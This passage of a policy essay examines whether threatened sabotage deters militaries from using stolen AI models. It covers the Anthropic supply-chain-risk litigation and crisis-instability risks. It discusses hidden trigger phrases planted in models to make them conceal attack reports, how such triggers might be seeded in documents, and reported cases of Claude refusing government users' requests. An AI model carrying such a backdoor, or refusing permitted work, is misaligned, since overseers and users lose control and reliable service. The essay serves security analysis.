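The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had been more sympathetic to the Department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against interference with how the Department obtained vital AI technology during a military conflict. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Department reaffirmed its decision in early June.

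On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk under the statute. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges relied on evidence that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also relied on a disagreement between Anthropic and the Department about whether the contract allowed the Department to use Claude in an ongoing operation overseas.

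The district court had taken a milder view of one such refusal. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record indicated the agency suspected malice.

The majority also worried that the model could behave unpredictably. At the hearing in May, Katsas said it might not work in the ways the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority's ruling left it to the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

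Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Section 3252 is about sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin found no reason to regard Anthropic as one. Section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, so it is probably easier to apply to an American supplier. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November.

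Neither court would have made the Department keep a model it distrusted. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its suppliers, but objected to the much broader measures it had taken. A thief has even more freedom, because it can reject a stolen model on suspicion alone and never has to justify the decision to a judge.

The case is only moderate evidence that doubt about a model keeps militaries from using it. Both courts traced the exclusion to the dispute over terms, although Lin blamed Anthropic's public criticism and the majority blamed its refusal of a term that the Department considered essential. In the April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges had already called a refusal by Anthropic the impetus for the designation. Before the dispute, the Department had used Claude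 for about two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, even though Claude was just as much of a black box then.

### Why a thief's doubts would be different

Each new version of a model that a customer receives gives the supplier another chance to plant a flaw. A stolen copy gets no updates, so the thief has to worry only about weaknesses that were in the model at the time of the theft or that its own retraining introduced. The government's final argument against Anthropic, about a poisoned update, would therefore not apply to a stolen model. If the thief steals the next version too, it will have to start testing again.

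A supplier can also target a flaw more precisely than the developer of a stolen model can. Anthropic made dedicated Claude models for national security customers, so in principle it could have changed those and left its other customers' models alone. A developer that plants a flaw to harm a thief usually has to endanger its own customers as well. A thief that understood this should worry less about planted flaws than the Department did.

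A thief should probably worry more about known weaknesses than a legitimate customer should, because a supplier normally repairs the faults it finds, but a thief gets no repairs. A supplier that sabotaged its own government's army would also face ruin and prosecution, while a developer that helped sabotage a foreign thief might have its government's support.

The restrictions that mattered to the appeals court would matter much less to a thief, who can train a model to stop refusing requests and hasn't agreed to any terms of use.

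The Department also had other companies to turn to. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the concerns it had, though he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". If those vendors' models were nearly as good, even a little doubt about Claude would have justified switching, but a thief may have no comparable model to switch to.

### Militaries that used foreign models anyway

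Chinese military researchers have openly used models made by a company in a rival country, which suggests that doubt about a model is not a strong deterrent. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at several Chinese institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's Llama models. They fine-tuned a version with 13 billion parameters to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, which is close to what the command post's model does. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised.

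The ChatBIT researchers must have known that an American company had trained their base model, and they used it anyway. But they did not say whether anyone had put the tool into service, and a prototype that fails in a laboratory does little harm. If *V* is 1 and *L* is 0.1, an army can accept a 91% chance of sabotage. Research papers are therefore weak evidence of what an army would trust in a war.

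Llama also gave the PLA less reason to suspect a trap than a stolen model would. Meta had released the weights publicly, so a planted flaw would have endangered its own users, and outside researchers could look for it. Llama's known weaknesses may have been a greater danger, but Meta had less of an advantage in finding them than the developer of a secret model would have.

The PLA seems to have become more interested in Chinese models as they improved. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had specified DeepSeek's models. When a capable domestic model is free, even slight doubt about an American one would be enough for an army to give it up. But the PLA might have switched without fearing sabotage, because the Chinese model was cheap, worked well in Chinese and suited a policy of relying on domestic technology. The PLA intelligence unit that kept outside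 models away from classified material may have been worried about leaks rather than sabotage.

Even a well-founded suspicion may not stop someone from using a system if they have no good substitute. In 1991 Iraq kept using its French-built air-defence network after France joined the coalition against it, because Iraq couldn't replace the network in time.

American agencies did not consistently avoid Anthropic's models either. In April 2026, within weeks of Hegseth's designation, journalists reported that the National Security Agency, part of his own department, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. The district court cited these reports. A California injunction had by then suspended one of the two designations, and the agency may never have shared Hegseth's view of the company. But it may also have decided that Mythos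 was useful enough to justify the risk.

The public examples probably make militaries look less cautious than they are. Researchers who build something on a foreign model often publish a paper about it, but an army that rejects one has no reason to tell anyone. If the model was stolen, the army would have to admit the theft to explain why it rejected the model.

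## How the threat could make a crisis more dangerous

An army may decide that a stolen model is useful enough to justify the risk of sabotage. Although the threat of sabotage has then failed to deter the army from using the model, it can still affect what both sides do in a confrontation. The danger is crisis instability, the pressure to strike or escalate early. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes the classic case, in which a state fears that a surprise attack would destroy its nuclear weapons, so it uses them first. The state might instead take a less drastic step, such as dispersing its mobile missiles, that makes nuclear use more likely later.

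A threat against a stolen model could destabilise a crisis even if the developer had no working trigger, because fear of an attack can be enough. The developer's government might use a trigger early because it expects the thief to repair the weakness, or take risks because it trusts the trigger too much. The thief might attack while its systems still work, or mistake an accident for sabotage. No study seems to have examined a crisis over a stolen model, so the evidence comes mostly from research on computer attacks, especially attacks on nuclear command.

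### Using a trigger before it stops working

The developer's government can keep the trigger phrase in reserve during peacetime. In a crisis, however, the army is likely to retrain its model on the latest reports, add filters or have officers check more of its work. If there is a 30% chance each week that one of these changes makes the phrase useless, it has only a 49% chance of still working after two weeks, so the government may want to use it immediately.

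A phrase that hides the report of an attack is useful only if there is an attack, so the government would have to start fighting early to benefit from it. Gartzke and Lindsay call a similar difficulty the cyber commitment problem. A state with a secret, short-lived way into an opponent's systems can't bargain with it openly, so it has reason to mobilise its forces and use its advantage before it disappears.

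Such a deadline could cause a war only if the government believed that the trigger works now, will soon stop working, and could not be replaced by another weakness. A developer with hundreds of recorded weaknesses would feel less pressure, unless it expected one round of retraining to remove most of them.

The government also has a good reason to wait, because the army can find and block the phrase after a single use. Hiding one warning is a small advantage compared with the harm of a war that diplomats might still prevent. The deadline probably matters only to a government that already expects to fight within days. In that case, the deadline could make the war start sooner and cut short any talks still under way.

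Preparing to use the trigger could itself be dangerous. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that hacking to prepare for a later attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary spying. After examining Chinese and American leaders' views and practices, it concludes that the risk of unintended escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed". A saboteur might put the trigger phrase into many documents in advance. If the army's technicians found it in 50 captured files, they might conclude that an attack was coming, even if the saboteur was only testing which files the model read.

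### Attacking while the systems still work

The army in the command post might also want to fight early, before anyone could make its model fail. Schneider (2019) calls this problem the capability/vulnerability paradox: the more a military depends on a digital capability that its opponents can exploit, the more unstable a confrontation may become. According to an earlier version of the argument, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2016), the United States might have to choose between suffering a crippling first strike and striking first to preserve its digital systems. Hoffman and Kim (2023), in a policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, apply similar reasoning to AI. If leaders discovered that someone had compromised one of their AI systems, they might doubt whether other critical capabilities would survive, and might deliberately escalate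 if war seemed imminent.

How likely would war have to be? Let *r* be the chance of war if the army waits, *f* the chance that sabotage would then make its systems fail, *L* what that failure would cost, and *C* the cost of fighting a war that waiting would have avoided. Attacking early makes sense only if

*rfL* > (1 − *r*)*C*

Suppose *L* is 50 and *C* is 100. If the army thinks there is a 30% chance that sabotage would succeed, it should attack early only if it considers war at least 87% likely. If a convincing threat raises that estimate to 90%, the threshold falls to 69%. So the threat can make an early attack more attractive, but only to an army that already thinks war is likely.

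Even this exaggerates the danger, because the formula applies only if attacking first would protect the army from sabotage. Firing missiles first removes the risk of losing them on the ground, but the army needs its model throughout the war, and the saboteur can deliver the phrase on the second day. The army could also switch the model off and have officers sort the reports. The argument is strongest when the army expects the opening hours to decide the war and no longer has enough trained officers to sort the reports by hand.

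A large wargame found little sign that people who feared sabotage would attack early. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state. In the first scenario, a neighbour provoked an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons. Some teams learned that the neighbour could probably shut down their nuclear command with a computer attack and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness.

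No team's written plan cited fear of this weakness as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had the weakness but no similar means of attack, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear use. One player said their team had doubted whether its nuclear deterrent was real.

But some of these teams made their forces more dangerous in another way, by allowing lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons or planning to automate the launch, so that an attack on the command network could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had attacked only the network. Acton warns that a state worried about computer attacks might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.

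If an army feared that an enemy could sabotage the AI model in its command post, it might let front-line units open fire without orders when headquarters stopped responding. The enemy would then gain less from sabotage, but an ordinary radio fault could start a battle.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

AI models fail without anyone's help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the command post's model has a 5% chance of failing by accident during a crisis week, and that an attack would make it fail half the time. If *q* is the probability the army gave to an attack before the failure, the probability afterwards is

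0.5*q*/(0.5*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*))

If the army thought an attack was 1% likely, a failure of the model raises that probability to about 9%. If threats had already persuaded it that an attack was 10% likely, the same failure raises the probability to about 53%. There may have been no attack in either case.

In this example, a failure multiplies the odds of an attack by ten (0.5/0.05). A failure would be stronger evidence of an attack if the model were more reliable. If it failed by accident in only 1% of weeks, a failure would multiply the odds by 50 and raise an initial suspicion of 1% to 34%.

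The army could also misjudge how often the model fails by accident. Reports in a crisis may differ from those the model learned from, so accidental failures could become more common just when officers are most worried about sabotage. Suppose the army thought there was a 10% chance of sabotage before a failure. If the true accident rate during the crisis were 20%, the failure should raise that estimate to only 22%. An army that still used the peacetime rate of 5% would raise it to 53%.

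Accidental failures at many command posts at once would look even more like a coordinated attack. If all the posts run copies of one model, a routine change in the format of incoming reports could make every copy fail at the same time.

Acton expects similar mistakes about nuclear command systems. A failure caused by bad design or ageing parts might look like a computer attack, and operators who would otherwise be blamed would have a motive to call it one. He adds that a sophisticated attack might leave no visible sign, so a state that believed its opponent was capable of one could conclude that it was under attack even if nothing had failed.

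A government may blame the wrong party for a real intrusion. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Someone with no part in the dispute could also find a trigger for a stolen model, particularly if the developer had published one as a demonstration.

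The army might not assume that a visible failure was sabotage. It can feed the report that caused the failure back into its model and look for a suspicious phrase. It also has a reason to doubt that the failure was sabotage, because a skilled saboteur would usually prefer a misreading that nobody noticed. If an attack caused a visible failure only 5% of the time, as often as accidents do, the army could not infer from a visible failure whether there had been an attack.

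An investigation takes time, however, and an odd phrase that confuses the model could have got into a report by chance. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the general problem as warnings that arrive before anyone understands them, and expects it to matter more as militaries use AI to detect and interpret threats. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, accidents are most likely to lead to fighting if states see an advantage in moving first and fear underreacting more than overreacting. The command post may be in that position, because an enemy would be most likely to sabotage its model just before attacking, so officers who believe someone has sabotaged it will probably also expect an attack.

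### Trusting an untested trigger

The developer's government might threaten more, or move its forces closer, because it believed it could make the thief's systems fail. It might then discover that the trigger didn't work. This could happen only if officials knew about the trigger, overestimated it, and acted differently because of it.

The wargame gives some support to this idea. Half of the treatment groups had a secret way to shut down the neighbour's nuclear command and were told it was highly likely to work. The table gives the share of teams that put their nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario and the share that used nuclear weapons in the second.

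| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A means of attack only | 41% | 21% |
| A means of attack and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages for the second scenario represent only about nine teams, since the 115 teams were split into four groups of roughly equal size. But if the means of attack had made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that all nine came from the half that had it. Of the teams that had the means of attack and no weakness of their own, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Schneider and colleagues think the players were overconfident about what their attack could do. Many wanted to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and planned air strikes or special operations for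 the same purpose.

Officials with a trigger for a stolen model might be more careful than the players were. The players had a means of attack that was deliberately made unrealistically powerful, and they were told it would probably work. No opponent responded to their moves, and nobody died. Officials would also hear from technicians who knew how little of the thief's system they could see. Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how hard it is to get remote access to a nuclear command network and control it covertly.

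Those technicians' doubts may not reach the people making decisions. If the company reports that a phrase works on 60% of the retrained copies it has tested, a minister may hear that the attack has a 60% chance of success. In the earlier invented example of a single command post, 60% was the chance of completing only the first of four steps, and the overall chance of success was 1.8%. Secrecy makes the mistake more likely because fewer people can question the estimate. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to overestimate their own side's ability to attack computers while underestimating its weaknesses.

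A failed trigger could leave both sides worse off than if the government had never had one. Suppose the government sends a column of troops towards the border, expecting the trigger to make the army's model hide reports of the advance. If the reports get through, the army sees an advance with no warning or explanation. The government could claim that the advance was an exercise, but it would have given the army good reason to doubt that claim.

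### Evidence that leaders hold back

Most computer attacks have not led to wider fighting. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews studies of large collections of cases, computer attacks during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. Together they suggest that such attacks don't make crises more violent and can sometimes calm them. Proposed explanations include that most computer attacks have limited, short-lived physical effects and that they provoke a weaker emotional reaction than open force. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* similarly says decades of research have found that digital conflict does not typically lead to escalation.

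This is good evidence that sabotaging a model would not always start a war, but the past cases may be a poor guide to an attack on a command post. The Cato Institute also finds that computer operations have not escalated conflicts, but it describes them as mostly the work of spies preparing long-term access for covert action. During Donald Trump's first term, it warned that using them more like military raids could lead to escalation. Hiding a warning so that an army can attack is much closer to a raid than to spying.

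The effect may also depend on the crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that researchers should ask how computer attacks escalate conflicts under particular political conditions, rather than whether they do so in general. It names four mechanisms. In one, "Pressure Release", a government might retaliate for a border incident by disabling a supply depot's software instead of shelling the depot. In another, "Spark", the same action could look like preparation for an invasion if troops were already massing at the border.

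Doubts about a system can also prevent its errors from causing a disaster. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he did not fully trust the new system. An officer who had heard about hidden weaknesses in a stolen model might also want confirmation before acting on its warnings. But distrust could make the officer ignore a real attack, so it helps most when waiting for confirmation adds little risk.

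Sabotage could also prevent harm directly. If a trigger stopped the army's model from choosing targets, the army might have to postpone a strike, and diplomats would have more time to stop the war. But a failure that made the weapon hit the wrong place would cause harm, and the saboteur could not be sure which failure would happen. The army might also see a pause as dangerous. Acton says that the most an attack on nuclear command could realistically achieve is a "pause button", and that an attacker could use the pause to destroy weapons before their owner could fire them.

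The findings suggest that fear of sabotage alone is unlikely to make a government attack first. There is better evidence that leaders take risks when they think they can sabotage someone else's systems. The concern that an accident could be mistaken for an attack is based mainly on reasoning and a few past mistakes. Experiments could test it by showing teams an ambiguous model failure after only some of them have heard a threat. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how AI affects people making hard decisions about nuclear weapons.

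### Keeping models out of nuclear command

A misread report would matter most in a system that warns of nuclear attack. According to Schneider's 2026 article, these systems once relied on a few satellites, but modern networks combine data from many sensors and increasingly use machine learning to analyse it. Losing one sensor therefore does less damage, and AI can help maintain an overall picture when several are missing. But the data passes through a few processing centres, many of which serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a fault in one could affect both.

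She considers computer attacks that exploit leaders' trust in their data the most likely to cause escalation. The command post's phrase would exploit that trust, since the officers still believe a model that has given them a wrong answer. The saboteur might intend it only to hide a tank column. But an officer could forward the report to a nuclear warning centre, and if the centre used the same stolen model, the phrase might affect the model there too.

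Keeping stolen models out of nuclear command would prevent this. It would also remove the most dangerous reason to act early, because the army would not have to fear that a hidden phrase could disable its nuclear deterrent. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a person could still make that decision based on a warning that a model had misread, so a more useful rule would also cover the systems leaders use to determine whether an attack is under way.

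A complete ban would give up some of the benefits Schneider describes, such as a better picture of the situation when sensors fail. The CSET brief suggests that militaries instead give AI specific questions that suit it, leave people to interpret an opponent's intentions, and consider ruling out AI entirely in some areas. None of these measures would stop accidents or sabotage in a conventional command post from starting a conventional war.

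### A channel for reporting incidents

A direct line between governments could help when one of them suspects sabotage. After a summit in September 2026, the White House said the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. His remarks leave it unclear whether the channel was already working.

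The governments have published little about what they would report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely reason for a call would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country without anyone's permission. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command.

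The thief would find it awkward to report a failure in a stolen model, because it would have to describe a military system it wants to keep secret and perhaps admit to the theft. The developer's government might deny causing the failure, but it would probably do so even if it were guilty. Suppose an innocent government would always deny sabotage and a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time. If the thief thought sabotage was 53% likely, a denial would lower its estimate only to about 50%.

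The developer's logs might show that the model had made the same mistake for many customers, which would be better evidence of an accident than a denial. But sharing the logs would reveal a weakness that the thief could then repair, so the developer's government would have to care more about calming the crisis than about keeping the weakness secret. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful during high tension, but that its survival would depend on how well the governments protected sensitive information.

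### Leaving some targets alone

The developer's government could also promise not to use triggers against certain systems, such as nuclear command. This would reduce the thief's reason to delegate launch authority or to assume that a failure is part of an attack. It might also stop the developer's government from planning to disable nuclear weapons with an untested trigger.

Acton recommends that heads of state or government personally approve any computer operation against another country's nuclear forces or the networks that support them. Their advisers should offer at least one option that avoids nuclear systems, and should include people who understand how the other side would see the operation. The technicians who developed a trigger are not trained to judge how a foreign leader would react to it.

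A promise between governments would be hard to verify. Acton thinks it could still work because the victim of a violation might discover the intrusion and respond in kind. He argues that such promises can have some effect, citing a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping rejected hacking to steal commercial secrets. US counterintelligence officials reported in 2018 that there was less Chinese hacking than before the agreement.

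A promise not to trigger failures in nuclear command systems would be harder to keep than a promise not to hack them. A hacker can at least try to avoid networks that support nuclear forces, but the developer doesn't know where the thief has installed the stolen model. If the saboteur puts the trigger phrase into public documents, any copy of the model may read it. To keep the promise, the developer's government might have to stop using public channels to deliver the trigger.

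The thief can make a crisis safer without any agreement. It can keep enough officers to sort the reports by hand, record the model's inputs before each failure, and tell commanders how often the model fails by accident. The CSET brief recommends safeguards that detect tampering, and testing that includes senior leaders so that they can recognise failures. An army that could do without its model for a day would have less reason to attack early or to panic when the model failed. But it would also have less to lose from sabotage, so the threat would be less likely to deter it from using a stolen model.
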